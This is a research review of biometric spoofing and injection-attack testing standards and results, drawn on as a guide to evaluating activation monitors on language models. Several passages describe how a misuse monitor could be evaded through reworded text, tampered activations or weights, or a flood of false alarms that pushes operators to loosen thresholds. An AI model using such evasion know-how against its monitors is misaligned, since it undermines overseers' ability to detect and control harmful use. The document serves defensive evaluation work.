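The definition covers only attacks at the sensor, and the standard excludes all other attacks from its scope.

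### Images fed in behind the camera

That gap became more important when banks and other services began checking identities remotely. A customer opening an account might film their face with their own phone or laptop, which gives an attacker the chance to replace the video after the camera has captured it, without having to put a fake in front of the camera.

ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a proposal for a standard on these injection attacks, defines one as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts features. The attacker needs partial control of the device, which usually means nobody is supervising its use. The proposal notes that injection is easier on a computer than on a phone, where an attacker may need specialist skills.

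However, once attackers can inject altered data into a system, they can easily do so repeatedly. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* contrast injection attacks with presentation attacks, which are mostly manual and small in scale.

The proposal separates the method of getting data into the system from the data itself, and recommends a defence against each. To block the method, a developer might detect software that imitates a camera, or use cryptography to confirm that the video came from a trusted device. To catch fake video that still gets in, the system can look for visual flaws or ask the user to perform an action the attacker couldn't predict. These checks on the video are similar to those for presentation attacks, while blocking the method is ordinary computer security.

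The first formal specification for testing such defences was *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from CEN, the European standards body. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, draws on it. The comment period on a working draft, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, closed in June 2025, and Biometric Update still described the standard as in development in July 2026. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

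European regulation has moved faster. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports an end-2026 deadline for testing against both presentation and injection attacks. The deadline applies to companies with special status under EU law to provide services such as electronic signatures.

### Point, aim and instrument

Testers first classify an attack by where it enters the system. Serratosa lists eight entry points: the sensor, the software that extracts features from a scan, the software that compares them with a template, the template database, and four connections that carry data between these parts or deliver the final decision. ISO/IEC 30107 has a similar diagram with nine. A gelatin finger enters at the sensor, and an injected video enters on the connection just after it. An attacker who replaces another person's template with their own is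 attacking the database.

Biometrics also classifies attacks by the attacker's aim. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to match them to someone else. In evasion, which the standards call concealment, the attacker wants to avoid a match with their own record, usually because they are on a watchlist. Serratosa mentions four people arrested in 2009 while trying to enter Japan with surgically altered fingerprints. A wanted person who travels as somebody else has both aims.

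Evasion is generally easier than impersonation, because there are many more ways to avoid looking like oneself than to look like one particular person. Czajka and Bowyer point out that an impersonator needs an image of the target's iris or equivalent information, while an evader only has to obscure the useful detail in their own iris.

Last comes the instrument, which is the object or altered body part that the attacker presents. Instruments made in the same way belong to one attack type, which ISO/IEC calls a species. A batch of fake fingers made from the same material by the same process is one type, even if every finger has a different person's ridge pattern. (The standard uses "attack type" more broadly, to include the aim and the level of supervision.)

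The number of types has no obvious limit. Age, thickness, moisture, temperature and the proportions of a mixture can all affect how a detector responds to a fake finger, and ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone would yield tens of thousands of types. A detector's results on one set of types may not hold for another, which is the main difficulty in scoring it.

### What carries over to activation monitors

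Each part of the classification has a rough equivalent for a monitored language model:

| Biometric system | Activation monitor |
|---|---|
| Fake shown to the sensor | Crafted text sent by the normal route |
| Image replaced behind the sensor | Activations altered before the monitor reads them |
| Template or matching software altered | Weights of the model or probe altered, or the threshold changed |
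| Evasion of a watchlist | Concealment of a harmful use |
| Impersonation of a particular person | No close equivalent |
| Denial of service | False triggering, in part |
| One instrument, such as a fake finger | One crafted text |
| Attack type: fakes made by the same process | Texts reworded in the same way |

The main reason to keep crafted text separate from tampering is that the two require different access. Outside users of a commercial model can send it crafted text but can't tamper with it, because the model and the monitor run on the operator's computers. The operator is therefore better protected against tampering than a bank that has to rely on video from a customer's phone. This protection disappears if someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own machine, where they control the activations, the weights and any monitor.

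In research on monitors, an experiment that edits activations directly is closer to an injection attack than to a presentation attack. Evidence that ordinary users could fool a monitor therefore has to come from tests in which people or programs supply only text.

Customers who fine-tune a model on the operator's own service are hard to classify. They change the model's weights, which in biometrics would count as an attack deep inside the system, but the operator has given them a way to do so. Duan's results suggest that such fine-tuning could weaken a monitor even if the customer didn't intend it to.

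Concealment resembles evasion because the attacker only has to stay below the threshold, not hit a specific target. But an attacker evading a monitor also needs a useful answer from the model. That requirement is more like one in biometric impersonation, where a gelatin finger must match the owner's template as well as pass the check for fakes.

Measuring a monitor's missed-attack rate on plainly worded harmful requests is similar to zero-effort testing in biometrics. The result is useful because the requests are genuinely harmful, but nobody has tried to disguise them. A monitor with a low missed-attack rate on this test could still miss many attacks from people who have worked on their wording, just as the iris scanners' performance with strangers was a poor guide to their performance with printouts.

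### Where the comparison is loose

Impersonation has no close equivalent in misuse monitoring because a misuse monitor stores no template of any individual. Someone who poses as a biologist to make a harmful request look legitimate does something similar, but only needs to resemble a broad class of harmless users. Czajka and Bowyer describe a biometric version, in which a system admits anyone who matches any enrolled person and the attacker doesn't care which person they match.

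False triggering fits the biometric categories less well. The nearest attack is what Serratosa describes as denial of service, in which someone floods the system with noisy data. The operators may then relax the threshold or replace the machine with a security guard, and the attacker takes advantage of the weaker check. A flood of false alarms could lead a monitor's operator to do the same. False triggering also overlaps slightly with evasion, because ISO/IEC notes that a person forced to unlock a phone might disguise their own finger to be rejected. Neither case covers text planted in a document to make another person's harmless request set off the alarm. A fingerprint attacker normally presents the fake in person, whereas a language model's input in a single conversation may come from many people.

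A text monitor also can't use extra physical sensors, which are among the biometric designer's best options. A fingerprint scanner can measure something besides the ridge pattern to tell skin from gelatin, and ISO/IEC says that systems with attack detection often have extra sensors for this purpose. A language model receives only tokens, and crafted text is made of the same tokens as any other text, so a monitor has no equivalent of skin to check for. It has to judge what the text is for, which is closer to judging why someone is wearing make-up than to detecting gelatin.

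However, the lack of a sensor makes testing easier. Testers of fingerprint detectors often can't store an attack and replay it, because the extra sensors' signals are impractical to record together, and even slight changes to the hardware or software can make old measurements useless. A tester can save a prompt exactly and rerun it on every new version of a model, which takes only computing time.

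Attackers benefit from exact copying as well. A gelatin finger takes some work to make and wears out, and whoever uses it has to be at the scanner. If a text gets past a monitor, anyone with a copy can paste it into any number of conversations. Crafted text needs no more access than a presentation attack, but it can spread as easily as an injection attack.

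## How do biometric tests score a detector against many kinds of attack?

People can copy an attack that works, so a detector that always misses one type of attack may be more dangerous than one that is mediocre against every type. ISO/IEC illustrates this with two hypothetical systems and ten attack types. One system catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other catches 85% of each type.

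The first system has the better average, but ISO/IEC considers it the worse of the two in a security analysis because, once somebody reveals the tenth type, attackers can use it to get through every time. If the operator can stop people using the tenth type, the first system is better, because it detects every remaining attack and the second can still be beaten with any of the other types.

### Scoring each type separately

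For this reason, ISO/IEC defines APCER, the biometric term for the missed-attack rate, for one attack type at a time. A tester who wants a single figure should use the rate for the most successful type among attacks of similar difficulty. That figure is 100% for the first imaginary system and 15% for the second.

As with activation monitors, a missed-attack rate means little without a false-alarm rate, so testers often fix the false-alarm rate at, say, 1%. With 1,000 genuine presentations, they would set the threshold so that the detector flags ten of them, then count the attacks that score below the threshold. Two detectors tested this way have the same false-alarm rate, so their missed-attack rates can be compared.

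Attack success rates from different laboratories may not be comparable, because they depend partly on the tester's skill. ISO/IEC warns that a rate above zero proves only that attacks of that type can succeed, so attackers may succeed more often than the reported rate. Czajka and Bowyer summarise the advice as treating a type of attack as successful once a single attempt has got through.

In 2015, the organisers of LivDet-Iris, a competition for detectors of fake irises, averaged the results over two types of attack, paper printouts and patterned contact lenses. The averages suggested a large improvement since 2013, but they couldn't show whether detectors had improved against both types or only one.

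The 2017 competition scored detectors separately on fakes that resembled the training examples and fakes with different properties, which showed a difference that one pooled figure would have hidden. The best detectors missed less than 1% of the familiar fakes. The overall winner missed about 15% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and almost 30% in the hardest dataset.

### The trouble with ACER

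ACER, the average classification error rate, is the average of the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate. Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff-IrisPAD* that the 2017 edition of the ISO/IEC standard deprecated ACER, but researchers still commonly report it to compare their detectors with earlier ones.

One flaw in ACER is that it gives the two errors equal weight, however much harm each does. Suppose detector A misses 18% of attacks and flags 2% of genuine users, while detector B misses 2% and flags 18%. Both have an ACER of 10%. In 100,000 presentations that include 100 attacks, A misses 18 attacks and stops about 2,000 genuine users, while B misses 2 attacks and stops about 18,000 genuine users. A bank might accept B's false alarms to prevent fraud, but the operator of an automatic border gate probably couldn't.

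ACER is also ambiguous, because researchers disagree about which missed-attack rate to put into it. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) uses the rate for the worst attack type. *ViT Unified* (2023) reports an average over all types "for simplicity". The choice can reverse a ranking. If both of the imaginary systems above have a false-alarm rate of 2%, their ACERs are:

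| Missed-attack rate used | First system (one blind spot) | Second system (85% of each type) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over types | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6% | (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5% |
| Worst type | (100 + 2) / 2 = 51% | (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5% |

Averaging can also make a real detector look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs only on genuine iris images and tested it on eight types of attack. Its overall ACER was 30.52%, much lower than that of similar methods. They set the threshold to flag about 10% of genuine irises. If that rate held in the test, the detector must have missed about 51% of attacks on average, because ACER is the mean of the two error rates and (51 + 10) / 2 is 30.5.

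### Passing as real and matching the victim

APCER measures only the check for fakes. A thief with a copy of someone's fingerprint also has to produce a scan of good enough quality and match the owner's template. ISO/IEC therefore has a separate measure for complete systems, the impostor attack presentation accept rate or IAPAR. It is the share of impersonation attempts, again for one attack type, that end with the system accepting the attacker. (Older papers use a similar measure called IAPMR.)

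Say a tester presents 100 gelatin fingers. The detector passes 30 of them as real, and 12 of those 30 also match the owner's template. The APCER is 30% and the IAPAR is 12%.

Testers have to measure the IAPAR on the whole system, because they can't reliably calculate it by multiplying the rates for each part. Suppose 30 of the 100 copies pass as real and 40 would match the template. Multiplying 30% by 40% gives 12%, but this assumes that passing as real and matching are unrelated. A carefully made copy may well be better at both. If all 30 copies that passed as real also matched, the IAPAR would be 30%.

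A manufacturer could also reduce the IAPAR to zero by making a system that rejects everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard discourages this with RIAPAR, which adds the IAPAR to the share of genuine users that the system rejects at the same threshold. A system with an IAPAR of 12% that rejects 3% of genuine users has a RIAPAR of 15%, while a system that rejects everyone has a RIAPAR of 100%. Because RIAPAR adds two different errors, it has some of the same problems as ACER when reported alone.

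People evading a watchlist don't need to match anyone, so different measures apply to them. ISO/IEC requires test reports to state which kind of attacker the testers assumed.

For a monitored language model, the nearest equivalent of IAPAR is the share of crafted texts that get past the monitor and also get a useful answer from the model. A test that counts every text with a low monitor score as a successful attack will overstate the danger if the rewording often makes the model's answer useless.

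### NIST's test of 82 face detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used per-type scoring on a large scale. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack presentations of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. Each algorithm received a photo or video of a face and returned a score from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack).

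All 82 algorithms had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 had a separate one for detecting evasion. NIST also used the impersonation attacks in the evasion test, because a person who imitates someone else's appearance looks less like themselves.

The table gives the percentage of attack photos missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The "best" algorithm differs from row to row. The "combined" columns show the results when the researchers added together the scores of four algorithms.

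| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, combined | Evasion, best | Evasion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, undisclosed | 7 | 0.4 | 13 | 6.2 |
| Type 2, undisclosed | not tested | not tested | 12 | 1 |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Type 4, undisclosed | 13 | 10 | 62 | 26 |
| Type 5, undisclosed | not tested | not tested | 0 | 4 |
| Type 6, protective face mask | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0 |
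| Type 7, undisclosed | 1.2 | 0.6 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Type 8, printed or replayed photo | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Type 8, zoomed in | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Type 9, undisclosed | not tested | not tested | 5.2 | 0.3 |

Four of the 82 algorithms caught every ordinary printed or replayed photo in the impersonation test, but even the best algorithm against Type 4 attacks missed 13% of them. To catch 99% of Type 4 attacks, the best algorithm had to flag 20% of genuine users, compared with about 0.01% for ordinary photos.

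The evasion result for Type 4 is much worse, although NIST used the same 619 attack photos for both tests. Fewer developers entered the evasion test, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because one CyberLink algorithm missed 13% of these photos with its impersonation function and 63% with its evasion function. A good result for one purpose evidently doesn't carry over to another.

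The best figures also overstate how well any single product performs, because they come from different algorithms. One algorithm from ID R&D missed none of the ordinary photos, 0.5% of the zoomed ones and 2% of the silicone masks, but also 10% of Type 1 and 42% of both Type 4 and Type 7. Its average miss rate over the six rows is about 16%. Counting every photo equally raises the average to about 25%, because nearly half the photos are of Type 7. Neither average shows that two types of attack succeed 42% of the time.

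A detector's rank can depend heavily on which error rate is held fixed. Against Type 1 impersonation, an algorithm from iProov had the fewest false alarms when the missed-attack rate was fixed at 1%. When the false-alarm rate was fixed at 1% instead, it tied for last, with a missed-attack rate of 100%. Any refusal to process a photo counted as an alarm, and the algorithm refused 1.6% of genuine photos, so no threshold could lower its false-alarm rate to 1%.

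Ngan and colleagues also checked whether false alarms fell more heavily on some groups of people. They set each algorithm's threshold to flag about 3% of white men, then compared the false-alarm rates for other combinations of race and sex. The rates differed between groups, but the pattern varied by algorithm, and no group was consistently worse off. An average false-alarm rate can hide a group of honest users who are flagged more often, just as an average missed-attack rate can hide a type of attack that the detector often misses.

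### Frames and hands

The zoomed photos are probably the most useful part of the test for anyone designing a monitor. The ordinary photos usually showed the edge of the print or tablet and the hands holding it, but the zoomed ones didn't. The faces were just as fake without these cues, yet errors rose for every algorithm, sometimes by a lot. In the evasion test, one algorithm from Aware went from missing 8% to 31%.

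So some detectors had apparently learned to spot a person holding a picture, a clue that stops working when the attacker moves closer to the camera. The probes that flagged harmless prompts for their phrasing had a similar weakness. Czajka and Bowyer warn that test data can accidentally contain such clues. If women make up a larger share of the genuine iris images than of the fakes, a detector might learn to treat mascara as a sign of a real eye. They recommend that every evaluation describe what the testers did to avoid such bias and estimate how much remains.

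### Adding detectors together

Ngan and colleagues got the combined results by adding the scores of four of the stronger algorithms. This works when the algorithms make different mistakes. If one gives an attack a score of −0.2 but the others give it 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the total is still high.

In the impersonation test, the combination matched or beat the best individual algorithm on every type. It cut the miss rate from 7% to 0.4% for Type 1 attacks but only from 13% to 10% for Type 4, presumably because the same Type 4 photos fooled several of the algorithms. In the evasion test, it helped with most types and cut the Type 4 miss rate from 62% to 26%.

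The combination, a simple sum that weights weak and strong algorithms equally, did worse than the best single algorithm in two cases. One of the four evasion algorithms, from Kakao Brain, caught every Type 5 attack on its own. Adding the others raised the missed-attack rate to 4%, because two of them missed 34% and 82% of those attacks. Against zoomed photos, the combination missed 15% of attacks, while two of its algorithms missed 7% and 12% on their own.

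The gains may also be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose algorithms that had done well on these photos and then tested the combination on the same photos. An operator would have to choose the four algorithms in advance and pay to run them all.

### Secret photos, fixed attacks

The developers sent compiled software to NIST, which ran it on its own computers, so they never saw the test photos and couldn't tune their algorithms to them. Czajka and Bowyer describe a 2014 iris competition with weaker protection against such tuning. The organisers updated the ranking after each submission, using the same 200 images every time, so entrants could see how each change affected their score. The winner caught every fake and rejected only 0.5% of genuine irises. Czajka and Bowyer suggest that the feedback may partly explain this accuracy.

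NIST had planned not to reveal any of its attack types, partly to discourage developers from preparing for particular ones. After seeing the results, it named only those that several developers could detect well. But all nine types were already publicly documented, so developers could have built defences against them, including the one behind the 13% and 62% figures.

Using a fixed archive of photos makes the comparison fair and repeatable, but it also means that nobody altered a mask or changed the lighting after seeing a detector's score. Real attackers can do that, and ISO/IEC recommends that testers refine their fakes repeatedly to find ones that succeed. The NIST test is therefore better for ranking detectors than for estimating how well they would stop a determined attacker.

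Its scope was also narrow, excluding injection attacks and detectors that use special sensors or ask the user to perform an action.

### What zero misses can prove

In the impersonation test, one algorithm missed none of the 207 photos of silicone masks, and Ngan and colleagues give its missed-attack rate as 0 ± 0. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the photos they had. Because the original sample contained no misses, none of the new samples could either, so the method would give ± 0 even if the algorithm's true missed-attack rate were above zero.

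A better way is to ask how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If the detector misses a share p of all such photos, and each photo is an independent trial, the probability of no misses in 207 photos is

(1 − p)²⁰⁷

At p = 1%, that is about 12%, so a detector with a true missed-attack rate of 1% would get a perfect score roughly one time in eight. The probability falls to 5% when

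p = 1 − 0.05^(1/207) ≈ 0.014

So the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit (3 / 207 = 1.45%). For the 1,417 ordinary printed and replayed photos, the limit is about 0.2%.

With 82 algorithms in the test, some could get a perfect score on the masks by chance. If every one had a true missed-attack rate of 1.4%, we would expect about four to do so.

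The limit is also too low if the photos aren't independent. If the 207 photos showed only ten different masks, and each mask either always fooled the detector or never did, there would be only ten trials, and the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. This is why ISO/IEC ties the uncertainty for each type to the number of fakes and people in the test, not just the number of presentations.

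Small samples can also produce false differences. In a comparison of photos with videos, the Kakao Brain algorithm missed 1% of impersonation attacks in photos and 4% in videos. There were only 79 attacks, so the difference is about two attacks.

A tester would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks without a single miss to show, with the same confidence, that the missed-attack rate is below 0.1%. Showing this for each of ten attack types would take about 30,000 attacks, and the result would apply only to those ten types.

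### Tests since 2023

NIST doesn't appear to have published a second round of results for these detectors. Its list of face tests that accept algorithms on an ongoing basis (NIST, 2016), last updated in April 2025, omits presentation attack detection. Slides from the same month, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), do include it among NIST's benchmarks.

NIST also runs a related test, *FATE MORPH*, for detectors of morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces. Its results, updated in January 2026, show the share of morphs each algorithm misses at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, with separate figures for different sets of morphs. The approach is the same as in 2023, but with a stricter limit on false alarms.

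The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested presentation attack detection more recently. Its first test covered 21 systems, six of which asked the user to do something. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS aimed for a missed-attack rate below 3% and recorded each system's highest rate across attack types and smartphones. The worst-case rule therefore applied to the phone as well as the attack type.

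Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the phone mattered a good deal. Four systems stopped every attack, but one missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, compared with a median of 2%. NIST's perfect scores for photos showed that good detection was possible, but the DHS test showed that a buyer could still end up with a system that missed most of them.

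DHS then ran a second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems missed no attacks. Results across the field were still uneven, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* concludes that attack detection is still far less advanced than face matching.

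These results don't overturn NIST's findings, and they don't show whether anyone can now detect the undisclosed Type 4. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the next DHS round will use harder datasets and also test deepfake detection. DHS plans to name the products in its published results for the round after that.

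## How do testers account for an attacker's skill, time and knowledge?

A detector that misses 10% of silicone masks may protect people better than one that misses 5% of printed photos, because far fewer people can make a silicone mask than print a photo. A missed-attack rate alone doesn't show how difficult an attack is. ISO/IEC's rule is to report the most successful type among attacks of similar difficulty, which assumes that testers can measure difficulty.

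### Adding up the effort

The usual measure comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which approved laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and the total is its attack potential. Version 3.1 of the scheme's manual, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, uses these points:

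| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
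| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several kinds of custom-made |

An attack worth 0 to 9 points requires only a "basic" attacker. The higher bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high. A product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works against it. If that attack is worth 15 points, the product resists enhanced-basic attackers but not moderate ones.

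Fake fingerprints make a good worked example. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, describes the effort behind several kinds of fake but gives no points. Applying the general points to those descriptions gives roughly this:

| Factor | Printed fingerprint | Gelatin finger from a mould | Detailed 3D-printed finger |
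|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day: 0 | A week: 1 | A month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Custom-made: 7 |
| Total | 1 (basic) | 9 (basic) | 18 (moderate) |

A scanner that accepts the gelatin finger doesn't qualify as resistant to even basic attackers. If the evaluator had estimated that the finger would take two weeks to make instead of one, the total would be 10 and the same scanner could qualify. The points depend on judgements like this one, so they are less precise than they look.

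The general points also leave out the difficulty of getting a copy of the victim's fingerprint or face, which is specific to biometrics. The FIDO Alliance cites a biometric framework called BEAT that adds this as a sixth factor. BEAT also scores each attack twice, once for working out how to do it and once for carrying it out. The two scores can differ widely, because an expert might need a month to develop a method for making a convincing fake that a beginner could then follow in an afternoon.

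ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), the part of the 19989 series that covers presentation attacks, adapts the Common Criteria to biometrics. The evaluator runs planned tests with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. Separately, the evaluator searches for weaknesses by trying variations on the fakes and rates the difficulty of any that work. A product could do well in the planned tests and still have a weakness that only the search would find.

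A Common Criteria certificate doesn't always mean that anyone tried to fool the sensor. *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021), by BIO-iTC, a group of companies, agencies and laboratories, sets the tests for fingerprint and face unlocking on devices, and makes the tests with fakes optional. The evaluator relies on the developer's own report for chance matches between strangers. BIO-iTC justifies this by assuming that people won't use the feature for security-sensitive services and that the device will limit repeated attempts.

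### FIDO's levels and limits

FIDO certification is simpler. Anyone can buy a phone and study it, so FIDO Alliance assumes that the attacker has easy access and needs only public knowledge. It sorts attacks into three levels by the remaining factors:

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen |
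| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video on a screen |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or custom-made | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face |

One demanding factor is enough to move an attack to a higher level; the factors are not added up. Playing a video to a camera is as easy as showing it a photo, but it is a Level B attack because a video of the victim is harder to get. Deepfakes appear at all three levels, depending on how sophisticated the software is and whether it needs one photo or a video.

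The laboratory chooses six Level A types and eight Level B types, and tests nothing from Level C. It recruits 15 people and makes one fake of each type for each person, or 210 fakes in all. It then presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. The score is the IAPAR, the share of attempts that get past the whole system. Version 4.1, from January 2025, sets these limits:

| Certificate | Limit for each type | Successes allowed out of 150 | Limit across all types |
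|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics on a device, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Biometrics on a device, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote face checks against an identity document | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 of 2,100 |

In remote checks, a product that let through ten attempts of every type would meet the limit for each type but fail the overall limit, because it would have let through 140 attempts in total.

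FIDO has tightened its rules. A draft from January 2018 set a limit of 20% for most types and allowed the rest to reach 50%. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020 and added a lower tier with a 15% limit in 2021.

Even a 7% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. FIDO allows up to five tries at a remote face check. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, the attacker would get in with probability 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. At 15%, the figure would be about 56%. The true figures are probably lower, because a fake that fails once is likely to fail again, and because FIDO expects developers to aim well below the limits to avoid failing the test by bad luck.

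But a product can also pass by luck. When FIDO measures chance matches between strangers, it allows for sampling error by applying its limit to the top of a confidence interval. For fakes, it only counts how many succeed. If a detector lets through 10% of a certain type of fake on average, 10 or fewer of 150 independent attempts will succeed about one time in nine, and the detector will meet the 7% limit for that type.

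The test attacks are partly adaptive, meaning the tester designs them against the particular defence. Four of the eight Level B types must suit the technology in the product. However, the laboratory must also give the developer its recipes and materials well before the test. NIST, by contrast, kept the attack types secret when it tested face detectors. FIDO's approach lets a developer object to an unfair test, but unlike a real attack, it also lets the developer prepare for the exact fakes the product will face.

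Injection attacks get much less scrutiny. For remote face checks, the developer has to document its protections against them, and the laboratory checks the documents.

### Fake voices that adapt to the detector

Research on fake speech instead made the test attacks harder without rating their difficulty. ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015, invites teams to build detectors for synthetic, converted or replayed voices. These fakes threaten systems that recognise people by voice, such as those some banks use for phone calls.

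*ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the third ASVspoof competition. The organisers used 17 systems to generate or convert speech, and kept 11 of them out of the training data so that entrants would face unfamiliar fakes. The main score combined the errors of the fake detector and the voice recogniser, weighted by how common and how serious the organisers assumed each error would be.

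The organisers acknowledged that this score did not meet Common Criteria standards, because it took no account of attack potential. They wrote that to include it, they would have to determine how long each attack takes, how much expertise it needs, what data and computing power it requires, and how familiar the attacker must be with the target system. They added that this would be far from easy.

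Their fakes were also not very adaptive. In the early competitions, the organisers checked that the fakes could fool a voice recogniser, but not that they could fool a detector.

ASVspoof 5 changed this. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, explain how they split a large collection of English audiobook recordings into three parts and involved two groups of outside contributors:

1. The first group used one part to build speech generators. The organisers trained stand-in detectors and a stand-in voice recogniser on the output.
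2. The second group built its own generators from another part, tried the fakes on the stand-ins and tuned the generators according to the results.
3. The tuned generators then imitated speakers from the last part, which supplied the test.

The organisers also included adversarial attacks for the first time. In these attacks, someone calculates changes to an input that are meant to cause a mistake. The organisers added filters designed to mislead the detector, the voice recogniser or both to some of the fakes. Seven of the 16 attack types in the final test had such filters.

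The organisers scored detectors by a cost. In the terms used for monitors, it is

cost = 1.9 × false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate

The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real voice: (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9. Unlike ACER, this cost distinguishes between the two imaginary detectors that tied at 10%. Detector A, which misses 18% of attacks and flags 2% of genuine users, has a cost of 0.218. Detector B, with the rates reversed, has a cost of 0.362.

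The table gives the lowest cost each detector could reach with an ideal threshold. It also gives each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

| Detector | Cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, an earlier design | 0.83 | 36.0% |
| AASIST, an earlier design | 0.71 | 29.1% |
| Best entry using only the supplied training data | 0.24 | 8.6% |
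| Best entry that could use outside data and pretrained speech models | 0.075 | 2.6% |

Both earlier designs had done well in previous competitions. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisier recordings and more advanced fakes caused the high error rates. Another possible reason is that the stand-in detectors included both designs, so the contributors had tuned their fakes against very similar detectors.

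### What the tuned attacks showed

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) later published the full analysis, *ASVspoof 5*, which covers 53 teams. For entries that could use only the supplied data, a filter designed to fool detectors made one kind of synthetic voice much harder to catch. Entries built on large pretrained speech models did far better, though filtered fakes were still generally harder for them to catch than unfiltered ones.

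But in each group of detectors, the hardest attack to detect used no filter, so testers who assumed that the most elaborate attack was the most dangerous would have missed it. For detectors restricted to the supplied data, the hardest was an old method that stitches together pieces of recorded speech, and for those with pretrained models it was a ready-made voice-cloning tool that anyone could download.

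Doing well against tuned fakes also didn't guarantee success elsewhere. Four of the top five teams in the unrestricted group ran their detectors on samples from other collections, with these equal error rates:

| Test recordings | Range across four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 13.1–25.6% |
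| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

The fakes from 2015 were up to a decade older than the detectors, and nobody had tuned those fakes against any similar detector. The detectors still made more than twice as many errors on the 2015 fakes as on the new ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that current detectors overfit to the quirks of particular datasets, much as some probes overfit to particular collections of prompts.

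The organisers also scored each detector at a threshold fixed in advance, based on how serious they assumed each kind of error to be. This threshold was about −0.64 on a scale where higher scores mean a voice is more likely to be real. The winning entry's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every fake. A simple rescaling largely solves this, but an operator who installed the detector without it would have had no protection.

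ASVspoof 5 is still only a partial test of adaptive attackers. The contributors tuned their fakes against stand-in detectors and finished before the entrants' detectors were available, so nobody aimed an attack at the winning entry. The organisers also kept some details of the attacks private. This prevents entrants from preparing for them, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) points out that it makes the results harder to reproduce.

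### Machine learning's rules

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly. Many of these defences had made standard attack programs fail without removing the weaknesses those programs were designed to find.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence to begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For an activation monitor, the threat model might describe an outside user who wants a useful answer to a harmful request, can change only the text, and knows the monitor's design but not its weights. Other researchers can then try to refute the claim that the monitor is secure under those conditions. Without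 stated conditions, a claim that the monitor is "robust" is too vague to refute.

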